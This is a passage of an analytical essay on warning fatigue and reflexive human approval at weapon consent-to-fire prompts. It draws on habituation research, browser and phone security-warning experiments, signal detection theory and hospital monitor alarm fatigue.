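# Warning fatigue and reflexive approval: what repeated prompts and alarms teach about consent to fire

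## What a consent-to-fire prompt is for, and why repeated prompts lose attention

A consent-to-fire prompt is a step at which a weapon system waits for an operator's explicit approval before it engages a target. It is meant to leave the decision to use force with a person, even when software has found the object, classified it and proposed a shot.

An operator at an air-defence console who has approved ninety-nine proposals in a row, all correct as far as anyone knows, might approve the hundredth within a second. A practical test of whether that approval still involves judgment is whether the operator would have refused if the target had been wrong. If not, it was a reflexive approval, given without examining the proposal.

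The answer affects how autonomous the weapon is in practice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a framework for describing AI agents in finance, notes that when human approvals are a formality, the system is more autonomous than its policy indicates. The same must hold for a missile battery. Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the US Digital Service, went further in Military Times in March 2026, calling a human whose sole function is to approve "not a safeguard but a design failure". His article is an opinion piece, and most of the evidence for judging its claim comes from outside weapons, because researchers have run few experiments on weapon consoles.

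### Slips, mistakes and the yes/no box

A confirmation prompt can catch a slip, which is an action the person did not intend, such as pressing the wrong key. It can also make the person reconsider a mistake, which is an intended action based on a false belief, such as the belief that an airliner is a bomber.

A yes/no box is suited only to catching slips. Norman (2013), in *The Design of Everyday Things*, explains why with two of his own accidents at a computer. In the first, he means to type a capital W but hits the wrong modifier key and triggers the command that closes the window. He expects a letter on the screen, so the confirmation box surprises him and he cancels. In the second, he wants to close a window, but the computer is about to close a different one from the one he is looking at. He expects the confirmation box this time, so he accepts without reading it and loses his work.

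On a weapon console, the second case is an operator who believes that a track is hostile and has just decided to engage it. A box that reads "Engage? Yes/No" gives no information about whether the track is hostile. Norman adds that careful monitoring can even make things worse after a mistake, because every step matches the wrong goal and the smooth progress adds confidence. His remedies are to display the object as prominently as the action and to make the action reversible. A console designer can adopt the first, but a launch is mostly irreversible.

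In the desk example, the box caught Norman's slip because he did not expect it. If every engagement brings up a prompt, the operator always expects it. The prompt may still catch an elbow on the wrong switch when nothing is going on, but it protects much less against a wrong selection during a real engagement.

People can also miss a mistake while trying hard to find it. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents in which the automation proposed actions and the pilots could disallow them. Each descent contained a conflict, either because the air traffic clearance had incompatible goals or because the automation carried it out badly. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. Eight descents are hardly enough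 to cause warning fatigue, and Olson and Sarter attributed the failures to poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next. So a missed error on a console does not by itself prove that the operator approved the action reflexively.

### Habituation

Reflexive approval has at least five causes, which writers on software design tend to conflate. In *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, a column for programmers, Platt complains that confirmation boxes give false alarms and, a sentence later, that users click through them automatically. These are separate causes, and a fix for one cause may do nothing for another.

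Habituation is a weaker response to a stimulus because it has been repeated. The standard definition, which *Habituation to pain* quotes, excludes tired muscles and tired sense organs. Davis and Egger, in *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, illustrate it with a cat that turns its head towards a ringing bell, then turns less and less as the ringing goes on. The early auditory pathway still carries the same electrical signal as before, so the cat hears the bell and has stopped responding to it. In 1966 the psychologists Thompson and Spencer drew up a list of nine features from the animal literature, and a group that met in 2007 changed only a few of them and added one on long-term habituation, as Rankin, in *Habituation revisited*, reports. These matter most for prompts:

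- The response declines with repetition, steeply at first and then more slowly. The decline is faster when the repetitions come close together and when the stimulus is weak. A very strong stimulus may produce no significant habituation.
- The response recovers, at least in part, after a pause. After several rounds of decline and recovery, though, each new decline comes faster.
- The decline spreads to similar stimuli.
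- A change brings the response back. A different stimulus can still draw a full response, and a strong interruption can revive the response to the old one: if a mouse runs past, the cat may turn to the bell again. This revival also wears off if the interruption keeps recurring.

If the list also applies to operators at a console, they would start each shift with their attention partly restored but tune out sooner as the weeks go by. They would pay less attention to a new prompt if it shared the style of older ones, and a startling redesign would work for a while. Eye tracking and brain imaging of people viewing computer warnings support some of these predictions, but the rest are extrapolated from much simpler responses.

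Spacing prompts further apart may not stop operators from habituating to them. Davis and Egger describe experiments in which animals' startle responses declined faster during a series of rapid repetitions, but widely spaced repetitions produced the larger lasting decrease when all the animals were later tested at the same interval. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, review evidence that habituation can be specific to the place where it was learned. An operator who has learned to ignore a prompt in the simulator might therefore pay attention to it again in combat, but nobody should rely on that without testing it.

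### Habit, false alarms and trust in the machine

A learned habit is a sequence of acts that has become an automatic response to a cue. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes habit from habituation by the stage at which each operates. Habituation weakens attention without the person's awareness, while habit governs behaviour. Habit also needs a reward, which on a computer is that the box disappears and work continues. List Apart's *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo* describes users who have learned the whole sequence as a physical habit, including the confirmation. At that point the prompt can itself cause a capture slip. In this type of slip, listed in UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020), a well-practised sequence takes over from a similar one that the person meant to carry out. An operator who sees that a target is wrong and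 means to refuse could still press "approve".

The cry-wolf effect is a loss of trust after false alarms. Designers usually set alarm thresholds very low so that the system misses few dangers, and as a result most alarms are false. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how operators then tend to trust the alarm less and respond to it more slowly and less often.

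A study of wild magpies in Western Australia shows how truth and repetition come apart. In *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness*, researchers played eight alarm calls to each bird. With no snake in sight, the share of time the birds spent vigilant fell from 59.4 percent after the first call to 9.1 percent after the eighth. With a snake present it went only from 71.6 to 56.1 percent. The number of calls was the same, so repetition alone cannot explain the collapse. (The sight of a snake may keep a bird alert whatever it thinks of the calls, so this is not a clean measure of trust.)

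False alarms don't consistently make people less responsive to true ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts that warned controllers of a possible conflict between aircraft. Forty-seven percent of the alerts were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore true ones or respond late to them more often. Controllers had often acted before the alert came, which suggests that they were relying on their own understanding of the traffic. Results from driving simulators are mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites some experiments in which false alarms reduced compliance and others in which they made little difference.

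Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation instead of making one's own check. It is most tempting when the machine has nearly always been right, whereas the cry-wolf effect develops when a machine has often been wrong. Either can lead an operator at a weapon console to consent to fire, by dismissing a caution such as "possible civilian aircraft" because earlier cautions were false, or by accepting the label "hostile" because earlier labels were true.

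Some deference to a good machine is correct, however. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) works out how an ideal operator would combine their own assessment with a machine's classification. That operator should need less evidence to accept an object as a target when the machine has flagged it, and more when it has not. Deference becomes a bias when it goes beyond what the machine's accuracy justifies, so nobody can identify the bias without knowing how accurate the machine is.

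### The cost of reading

The remaining cause is that people reasonably decide not to check prompts carefully when they are almost always right. Suppose that 1 prompt in 500 is wrong and that reading one properly takes 10 seconds. A reader who catches every error then spends an average of 500 × 10 = 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes, for each one found. A reader who catches only half the errors spends nearly three hours. Readers also go long stretches without finding an error, since the chance that the first hundred prompts are all correct is (499/500)¹⁰⁰, or about 82 percent.

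Spending 83 minutes reading prompts to avoid closing a document by mistake isn't worthwhile, so people who click through are behaving sensibly. Spending that time to avoid firing a missile at an airliner is well worth it. The effort of reading therefore doesn't excuse reflexive approval of weapon engagements, but operators may still approve reflexively because reading is tedious and the rare error affects them little until it happens. In a fast attack, the operator may also have less than the 10 seconds needed to read a prompt, in which case reading it lets a threat through.

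### Telling the causes apart

Approvals look the same whatever caused them, so to separate the causes, an experimenter has to change one thing and keep the rest the same.

| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The look or sound of the prompt, with the same content and error rate | Operators look longer at once, then less again as the new version becomes familiar |
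| Learned habit | The position of "approve" and "refuse" | Operators who have seen the problem still press the old position |
| Cry-wolf effect | The share of cautions that are false, with the same number of cautions | Responses to true cautions recover as operators notice the improvement |
| Automation bias | Whether the machine's recommendation is visible | Operators catch errors without it that they miss with it, given the same evidence and time |
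| Reasonable economy of effort | The stakes, the time cost of reading, or the error rate that operators are told to expect | Reading rises or falls to match |

The tests overlap somewhat, because a sensible operator might read an unfamiliar-looking prompt in case its content is also new, and that would look like recovery from habituation.

Records of ordinary work are harder still to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents, and found that approvals rose with experience while written comments declined. They lean towards habituation because they think reviewers whose trust had grown for good reason would approve more but inspect just as closely. That inference seems too strong, since under the effort argument reviewers would also inspect less if the code had become more reliable, and the researchers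 had no direct measure of whether the code had improved.

### Counting right and wrong approvals

Any proposal to engage concerns a right target or a wrong one, and the operator either approves or refuses. That gives four outcomes.

| | Operator approves | Operator refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Right target | Correct engagement | Wrongful refusal: a real threat may get through |
| Wrong target | Missed error: the weapon fires at something it should not | Catch: the operator stops the error |

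Prevalence is the share of cases that call for the unusual response. For a consent-to-fire prompt, it is the share of targets that the operator should refuse. The catch rate is the share of those wrong targets that the operator does refuse. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the catch rate. If 2 targets in 1,000 are wrong, an operator who approves everything is right 99.8 percent of the time but has a catch rate of zero.

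The response criterion is how much evidence a person requires before giving a particular answer, here a refusal. It is distinct from sensitivity, the ability to tell right targets from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such tasks, measures sensitivity as

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrongful refusal rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Take an operator who catches half of the wrong targets and refuses 2 percent of the right ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.05. Tell this operator to be more suspicious. With the same sensitivity, a catch rate of 90 percent comes with wrongful refusals of about 22 percent. In 1,000 proposals with 2 wrong targets, that is on average less than one extra error caught, at the price of roughly 200 more real threats refused.

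An experiment on counterfeit banknotes suggests the same trade-off. In *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features*, people whom the researchers had led to trust the notes less caught more counterfeits but also rejected more genuine notes. Sensitivity did not measurably change, though the shift in criterion only approached statistical significance. To raise the catch rate without causing more false rejections, a designer has to improve sensitivity, for instance with better evidence on the display. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human oversight of AI as a detection task and accordingly starts with whether people can notice and distinguish the relevant cues.

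How suspicious should an operator be? *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applies the standard answer to people who classify targets alongside automation. Recast for refusals, with p as the prevalence of wrong targets, the best threshold is

β* = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of refusing a right target / cost of approving a wrong one)

The operator should refuse when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a wrong target as from a right one. If 1 target in 500 is wrong and the two possible errors are equally bad, β* is 499, so only overwhelming evidence of a wrong target justifies a refusal. If approving a wrong target is 10,000 times as bad as refusing a right one, β* drops to about one twentieth, and the operator should refuse unless the evidence is more than about 20 times as likely to come from a right target as from a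 wrong one. People do not necessarily weigh rarity and harm this well. In the low-prevalence effect, best known from studies of baggage screening, people miss a larger share of the items they are looking for when those items are rare.

Rarity also makes the catch rate hard to measure, since most runs of a hundred prompts would contain no wrong target. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends showing reviewers deliberately wrong proposals and blocking them before they take effect. Even then, the sample is small. An operator who stops both of two planted errors has an observed catch rate of 100 percent, but a standard correction described in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) would lower it to 83 percent. The same paper warns that if a test scores only catches, it rewards blanket suspicion. The paper recommends mixing in items that are surprising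 but true, which on a weapon console would mean valid targets that look odd, and counting how many the operator refuses.

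## Browser and phone security warnings, and warnings that change their appearance

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, used the reporting systems in Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox to record how people responded to 25.4 million full-page security warnings during ordinary use in the spring and early summer of 2013. Users could turn back or continue to the website. The override rate, the share of warnings they continued past, ranged from 7 to 70 percent.

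| Warning | Meaning | Override rate in Firefox | Override rate in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | The site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | The site may be imitating another one to steal passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate (SSL) | The browser cannot confirm that it has a private connection to the real site | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Both browsers base their malware and phishing warnings on a list Google maintains, which is so rarely wrong that Akhawe and Felt treat its false alarms as negligible. Nearly every override of these warnings is therefore a missed error, so Firefox's malware warning has a catch rate of about 93 percent. The users had no special training and were trying to do something else. If everyone ignored every warning, all six figures in the table would be close to 100 percent.

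In a 2009 laboratory experiment by Sunshine and colleagues, between 55 and 100 percent of participants clicked past certificate warnings, depending on the browser and the website. Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment, and more than 40 percent of their participants said that the laboratory setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Simulator studies of weapon consoles have the same problem, since participants know that their decisions won't kill anyone.

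The certificate figures are harder to interpret because many of these warnings are false alarms. An attacker who intercepts the connection triggers one, but so does a site owner who forgot to renew a certificate, and the browser usually can't tell the difference. Some of the people who continued past the warning in Chrome were probably right to do so.

Part of the gap between the two browsers also comes from how warnings were counted. Firefox by default stored a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt describe a person who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times. The same behaviour gives an override rate of 50 percent in Firefox (one warning out of two) and 90 percent in Chrome (nine out of ten). Chrome also blocked faulty connections to some important sites outright, so its figures left out the warnings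 that people were perhaps most likely to heed. This blocking could account for up to 15 of the 37 points between the browsers. An auditor who judges a weapon console by its approval rate would have to check for similar distortions.

Chrome users respond to certificate warnings in a way that looks like fatigue. The most common fault, a certificate from an issuer the browser does not trust, caused 56 percent of the warnings. Users overrode 82 percent of these and made about half of their decisions within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates caused only 18 percent of the warnings. Users overrode 57 percent of those and made about half of their decisions within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt take this as a sign of warning fatigue, but they also offer another explanation. An expired certificate surprises people because it appears on a site that used to work, whereas an untrusted issuer produces a warning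 on every visit. Someone who has visited a club's website forty times without harm has some reason to continue, and decision times don't distinguish that person from someone who no longer reads the warnings.

Technical expertise didn't clearly make users more careful. Linux users, who are probably more technical than average, overrode 35 percent of Firefox's phishing warnings, against 9 percent for Windows users, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. The pattern did not hold for every warning, and an operating system is a crude measure of skill. Still, the difference is a reason not to assume that a trained weapon crew will be more careful with prompts than the public.

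### What redesigned browser warnings achieved

In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues tested how much of the gap in override rates between Chrome and Firefox came from the look of the warning page. For ten days in August 2013, they showed randomly chosen Chrome users either the ordinary certificate warning or one of six alternatives. A copy of the Firefox page lowered the override rate from 67.9 to 56.1 percent. All the participants used Chrome, so differences between Chrome and Firefox users cannot explain the 12-point drop. The researchers estimate that design, including Firefox's final pop-up dialog, explains between a third and a half of the gap.

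Several design features had almost no effect. Pictures of a policeman, a staring criminal and a red traffic light left the override rate between 66.5 and 68.9 percent. Applying Google's house colours and button style to the Firefox page made no difference. The copied page also required a second click, and 98 percent of the people who made the first click made the second. About 15 percent of the people who reached Firefox's real pop-up, which displayed more technical information, turned back. People asked only for an extra click mostly repeat the decision they have already made, as Norman did when he closed the wrong window.

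A larger redesign followed. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, in *Improving SSL Warnings*, replaced the technical text with a short plain message, made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link for proceeding behind the word "Advanced". They tested the text and the layout separately:

| Version | Override rate |
|---|---|
| Old text, old layout | 69.1% |
| New text, old layout | 67.9% |
| New text, new layout, grey background | 41.7% |
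| New text, new layout, yellow background | 46.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the layout. Google released the grey version to all Chrome users in August 2014. The override rate fell from 63 to 38 percent and was still 39 percent several months later.

People hardly understood the new warning any better. In a survey, Felt and colleagues asked whether someone who ignored the warning while checking email might get malware on the computer or might have the email read by a hacker, which is the correct answer. With the old text 38 percent answered correctly, and with the new text 49 percent did, about the rate expected from guessing.

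The redesign therefore made people more willing to turn back, which signal detection theory calls a shift in response criterion. There is no evidence that it improved their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell an attack from a false alarm, because the researchers had no way of knowing which warnings came from real attacks. The shift is still good for a browser, since turning back from a harmless website does far less harm than refusing to fire on a real threat at a weapon console.

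The improvement lasted, but most Chrome users saw one certificate warning a month or fewer, so they had little opportunity to habituate.

Google has continued to ration its warnings. In October 2026 it changed Chrome's default so that the browser asks for the user's permission before making an unencrypted connection to a public website. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that the main weaknesses of the older "Not Secure" label were that people could overlook it and that it appeared only after the connection had already exposed their data. Like a consent-to-fire prompt, the new prompt appears before the action it asks the user to approve.

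A prompt at every unencrypted page would have interrupted people at about 1 page visit in 50. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google reduced that number. Chrome does not repeat the prompt for an insecure site that the user visits regularly, and it does not show the prompt for private addresses such as a home router's, where an attacker would already have to be on the local network. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one prompt a week. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes early figures from Google for the full release, which show that nearly 95 percent of desktop users see no prompts in a given week and fewer than 1 percent see three or more. These figures don't measure how well people respond to the prompt.

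Rationing warnings works for Chrome because the software can handle most connections without user input. A weapon system that must obtain consent for every engagement can't ration its requests, even if most engagements are routine.

### Consent boxes that appear whether or not anything is wrong

Browser warnings are risk-triggered prompts, which appear only when a case meets a stated test of danger or doubt. All the override rates above come from prompts of this type. A consent-to-fire prompt that appears at every engagement is more like a software licence agreement or a cookie banner, which people see whether or not anything is wrong.

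Böhme and Köpsell, in *Trained to accept?* (2010), showed each of 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of twelve versions of a consent dialog. The researchers distinguished considered answers from automatic ones by how long people took and whether they opened the online help. The more a dialog resembled a licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it blindly. Polite wording and buttons that pointed to a voluntary decision made people less likely to consent, although the researchers had expected the opposite from social psychology.

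They suggest that years of compulsory licence agreements had habituated people to anything that looked similar. That would fit the general rule that habituation spreads to similar stimuli, but their experiment varied the look of the dialog, not the number of licence agreements each person had already seen. People may also have sensibly concluded from the format that they had to accept, since refusing a licence agreement usually means going without the software.

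Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024), in *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, had people install a browser extension that varied the cookie banners they saw while browsing. People accepted all cookies more than half of the time even when the banner used no manipulative design. The most effective manipulative design hid the consent options behind an additional click.

That looks inconsistent with Chrome's extra click, which deterred almost nobody. A likely explanation is that most people care only mildly about refusing cookies, so a small obstacle puts them off, while someone who has decided to visit a website cares more about getting there. Operators who believe that a missile is coming in want to fire at it, so an extra click would probably deter very few of them.

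Other studies suggest that people carry their responses over from one message to another. Vance and colleagues summarise two of them. Sunshine and colleagues found that participants remembered how they had answered earlier security warnings and gave the same answer to new ones, even when the risk had changed. In an experiment by Krol and colleagues, 81 percent of participants ignored a warning about a download, and 56 percent of those later blamed their daily exposure to warnings in general. The 56 percent figure depends on people knowing why they ignored the warning, and they may have just given a respectable excuse.

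Ordinary notifications could further dull people's response to security warnings. A study of 40,191 Android users, also cited by Vance and colleagues, counted nearly 26 notifications a day per user. To test whether they have this effect, an experimenter would have to give one group many notifications and another group few, then show both the same unfamiliar warning. In 2018 Vance and colleagues listed this kind of carry-over as a topic for future research.

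Designers have acted on the possibility anyway. In the 2014 redesign, Felt and colleagues reserved red backgrounds for malware and phishing warnings. Certificate warnings are false much more often, and they worried that people who confused the two kinds would distrust the malware and phishing warnings as well. A weapon console that uses the same style of dialog box for routine acknowledgements and consent to fire would run the same risk.

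### Changing warnings in the brain scanner

If habituation depends on a stimulus staying the same, a designer might slow it with a polymorphic warning, whose appearance changes from one showing to the next. Most of the evidence for this idea comes from Anderson, Vance, Kirwan, Jenkins and colleagues at Brigham Young University. They theorize that the brain stores a model of a warning when it first appears and compares later warnings with it. When the two match, the person's response weakens. A warning that keeps changing should match less well, so the response should weaken more slowly.

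The group first tested twelve variations during single sessions in a brain scanner. The four that held attention best were adding a symbol such as an exclamation mark, turning the background red, making the warning jiggle as it appeared, and making it zoom in. A single session could not show whether the benefit would last overnight or through a week of use.

Vance and colleagues therefore scanned people on five consecutive days, at the same time each day. They recruited 16 students and lost one to a scanner fault. Each participant saw 40 security warnings, 20 that always looked the same and 20 that changed. Every warning appeared four times a day, and the changing ones went through all four variations in random order. The resulting 160 warnings a day were mixed with 100 pictures of ordinary software. Twenty of the pictures were new each day, so that the researchers could separate habituation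 to repeated images from general tiredness. Each image stayed on the screen for three seconds, and participants rated how severe each warning was.

The researchers measured attention by recording brain activity with a scanner and by using an eye tracker to count fixations, the brief pauses of the eye on one spot. When people see the same image again, activity in the brain's visual areas falls and they make fewer fixations.

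Both measures fell within each day and across the week. The average number of fixations per image dropped from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline but did not stop it. Within a day, fixations fell by 0.31 with each further showing of a static warning and by 0.20 with each further showing of a changing one, a rate about a third lower. Over the whole week, they fell by 0.115 per showing for static warnings and 0.091 for changing ones, a rate only about a fifth lower.

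Attention partly recovered overnight. The first view of a warning in the morning drew on average 0.37 more fixations than the last view of the day before. Three repeats within a day reduced fixations by about 0.76, so the overnight break restored roughly half of the loss. In the eye-tracking data, the recovery seemed to shrink as the week went on. The scans showed no clear trend, though the recovery they measured was no longer statistically significant by the fifth day.

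The researchers had also expected attention to recover more overnight when the warnings changed, because an unstable memory should fade faster. Neither the scans nor the eye-tracking data supported this. Variation seems to slow the loss of attention while the warnings keep coming, but it doesn't seem to increase recovery after a rest. With only 15 participants, the study could easily have missed a small difference.

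The small sample is a bigger problem for the advantage of changing warnings than for the decline with repetition, which was large. Vance and colleagues defend the sample size with a pilot study, which indicated that four people would be enough to detect the effect of repetition. The difference between static and changing warnings was much subtler, and in the scans most of the relevant brain regions only just reached statistical significance for it.

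*What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, an earlier conference paper by the same group (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues), reports the same pattern and adds that attention fell sharply after only the second showing. It describes the participants identically, including the scanner fault, so it almost certainly covers the same 15 people and is not a replication.

### Three weeks of warnings on people's own phones

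The scanner experiment could not show whether people who look less at a warning also make worse decisions, since they might recognise it at a glance and still do the right thing. Vance and colleagues measured decisions in a second experiment.

They built a web-based app store and told students that an outside party ran it. Each weekday for three weeks, the students chose three of ten unfamiliar apps, installed them on their own Android phones and ranked them. A click on "Download" brought up a list of the permissions that the app wanted. Most were harmless, such as setting an alarm. Four were forbidden:

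- charging purchases to the user's credit card
- deleting the user's photos
- recording from the microphone at any time
- selling the user's browsing data

Students were told not to install any app that asked for one of these, and were warned that they could lose course credit for reviewing too many such apps. They all had to pass a quiz on the list before starting.

Of 134 students, 102 took part long enough to be counted. Together they saw 7,248 warnings, about 4.7 each per weekday, and 2,695 contained a forbidden permission. The researchers defined adherence as the share of these dangerous apps that the students rejected, which is a catch rate.

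The warning always looked the same to 55 of the students, apart from the permissions listed. The other 47 saw a version that changed its appearance. It had 16 variations, half of them animated (in one, the warning flipped over). The store rotated through four variations at a time and switched to a new set every four days.

| | Adherence at the start | Adherence after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Static warning | 87% | 55% |
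| Changing warning | 87% | 76% |

By the end, students with the static warning were installing nearly half of the apps they had been told to reject. They still remembered which permissions were dangerous. In a survey after the experiment, students rated their concern about the four forbidden permissions at 6.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.0 for the harmless ones.

The statistical model gives a sense of the pace. With each warning that a student had seen, the logarithm of the odds of a correct rejection fell by 0.027 in the static group and by 0.027 − 0.015 = 0.012 in the changing group. The odds therefore halved after ln 2 / 0.027 ≈ 26 static warnings, or after ln 2 / 0.012 ≈ 58 changing ones. For these students that meant a little over one working week against nearly two and a half. (The second figure is loose. The uncertainty in the difference between the groups allows anything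 from about 30 to about 300 warnings.)

If the same rates applied to an operator who answered 60 prompts per shift, the odds would halve before the middle of the first shift with a static prompt and near the end of it with a changing one. The decline might be steeper, because the prompts would come closer together.

As in the scanner, time off seemed to help, and changing the appearance did not add to the benefit. A rest of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of a correct rejection, but this result was only just significant in a one-sided test and would have narrowly missed significance in the more usual two-sided test.

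Nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app, so they may have concluded that the warnings were empty. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this cry-wolf explanation but reply that it applied equally to both groups. The absence of harm therefore doesn't easily explain the 21-point difference between the groups at the end. But a loss of belief in the danger could still account for some or all of one group's fall from 87 to 76 percent, and for a similar part of the other group's larger fall.

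Dropout may also have biased the results. If the animations drove away the least patient students, the ones who stayed would make the changing warning look more effective than it is. The static group did end up larger, but that could be chance.

### How far the result stretches

The experiment lasted three weeks, a short time compared with years of service. Its 16 variations were enough for 16 weekdays, and it ended after 15, so the students were still seeing new designs in the final week. The experiment therefore could not show what happens once the designs start to repeat. Basic research on habituation gives a reason for pessimism, since the effect of novelty also wears off.

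The students also had to reject requests far more often than a weapon operator would. About 37 percent of their warnings contained a forbidden permission, so a typical student saw one or two a day. Even at that rate, the static group's catch rate fell by 32 percentage points in three weeks. An operator might go months without seeing a target that should be refused. Because of the low-prevalence effect, the phone experiment probably understates the problem.

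The students' task was also easier because anyone who read the list of permissions could see whether it contained one of four phrases, so paying attention was almost enough to guarantee the right answer. A weapon operator can read a prompt carefully and still approve the wrong target. Changing how the prompt looks adds no information about the target, and if it jiggles for every target, the movement doesn't help the operator tell which one is wrong. Whether weapon consoles should use such effects at all is partly a separate design question.

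A 2007 laboratory experiment by Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón, who were not part of the Utah group, gives some support for varying a prompt. According to a summary by Vance and colleagues, people in risky situations ignored a security warning less often when its buttons appeared in random positions. Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón attributed this to reduced habituation. But moving the buttons would also disrupt a habit of clicking in one place, so the experiment does not show that people paid more attention to the message.

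In the Chrome experiments, new pictures and colours barely changed what people did, while a layout that steered them towards the safe choice changed it a lot. These results are compatible with the phone experiment, since each Chrome user saw only one version of the warning and saw it rarely. But they suggest that a different look does little by itself, and that changing warnings helps, if at all, by interrupting frequent repetition.

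### Making people handle the important text

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues studied whether people notice when the contents of a familiar-looking dialog change, a problem closer to that of the operator whose hundredth target is wrong. In a 2013 online experiment, they showed people a dialog many times in quick succession and then altered its message. Only 14 percent noticed the change immediately, according to the summary by Vance and colleagues. A 2014 follow-up compared four frequencies of exposure and found that showing the dialog more often cut the share of people who noticed to about a third.

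Their remedy was to draw attention to the key text in the dialog. Some designs only highlighted it, while others withheld the risky option until the user had done something with the text, such as typing it out or sweeping the pointer across it. Felt and colleagues cite the group's finding that small hurdles in installation dialogs led people to make better decisions about what to install.

These hurdles differ from Chrome's second click, which people could make without reading anything. To type a software publisher's name, the user has to look at it long enough to copy it. On a weapon console, the equivalent would be entering the track number or target type before the system accepts consent. This takes a few seconds each time, and it only helps if the text the operator types would reveal the error, which it would not if the display had misidentified an airliner and the operator correctly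 copied "hostile aircraft" from it.

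## Patient-monitor alarms in hospitals

Nurses have more training than the people who click through browser warnings, and a patient may die if they ignore the wrong alarm. That makes them a better guide to how a weapon crew might respond to repeated alerts, even though a hospital alarm works differently from a consent-to-fire prompt.

### How a monitor raises an alarm

A bedside monitor measures a patient's heart rhythm through electrodes on the skin. It usually also measures blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen. Some alarms go off when a measurement stays outside a fixed limit for a few seconds, for example when the heart rate exceeds 130 beats per minute. Others go off when software detects a change in the heart's rhythm, such as asystole, in which the heart stops beating. Technical alarms signal faults such as a loose electrode.

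Many of these alarms are false. A patient brushing their teeth can disturb the signal enough to make it look like a lethal rhythm. Others are accurate but nonactionable, meaning staff don't need to do anything about them.

Pelter and Drew (2015) explain in *Harm From Alarm Fatigue* that monitor manufacturers, like most alarm designers, accept many false alarms in order to miss few dangers. This is sensible for any single alarm, since an unnecessary trip to the bedside is far less harmful than an undetected cardiac arrest, but thousands of false alarms can cause the cry-wolf effect.

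*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm recorded in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients that month. Their monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent text messages. The other 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per occupied bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

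Four nurse scientists then reviewed 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal rhythm and judged 88.8 percent of them false. The average is somewhat misleading because a single patient with a weak electrical signal accounted for 45 percent of the reviewed alarms. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80 percent of the rest were too. The share of false alarms ranged from 32 percent for ventricular fibrillation to 97 percent for an abnormally slow ventricular rhythm, and was two thirds for asystole.

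True alarms often needed no treatment either. There were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially lethal heart rhythm, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

Fixed limits caused some of the most excessive alarms. One patient had a persistent irregular heart rhythm and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135 beats per minute, just above the alarm limit of 130. Nobody adjusted the settings, and the monitor went off an average of 211 times an hour for six days.

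### Deaths after missed or silenced alarms

*Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), an alert from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, lists 98 alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012. Eighty of the patients died and 13 permanently lost some function. Most reporting is voluntary and covers only a small proportion of incidents, so the figures are a poor measure of how common such deaths are.

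The alert names alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor but gives no count for it. It counts 36 incidents in which someone had wrongly turned an alarm off, 30 in which the alarm system was missing or inadequate, 25 in which the alarm could not be heard everywhere, and 21 in which the settings were improper, though an incident could have several factors. In many of these cases, there may have been no audible alarm for staff to ignore.

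Fatigue can still be the reason an alarm is off. Pelter and Drew describe a 54-year-old man, hospitalized with chest pain, whose monitor kept giving false asystole alarms overnight. The nurse checked on him several times and found him well each time, and a doctor also checked him. They then silenced all his alarms. About four hours later the nurse found him dead, probably from an abnormal rhythm that the monitor would have detected. Both clinicians had paid attention and correctly judged the alarms to be false, but they erred in silencing them all, which removed his protection against a true one. They could have switched the monitor to an electrode position with a stronger signal instead.

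### Why nurses respond slowly

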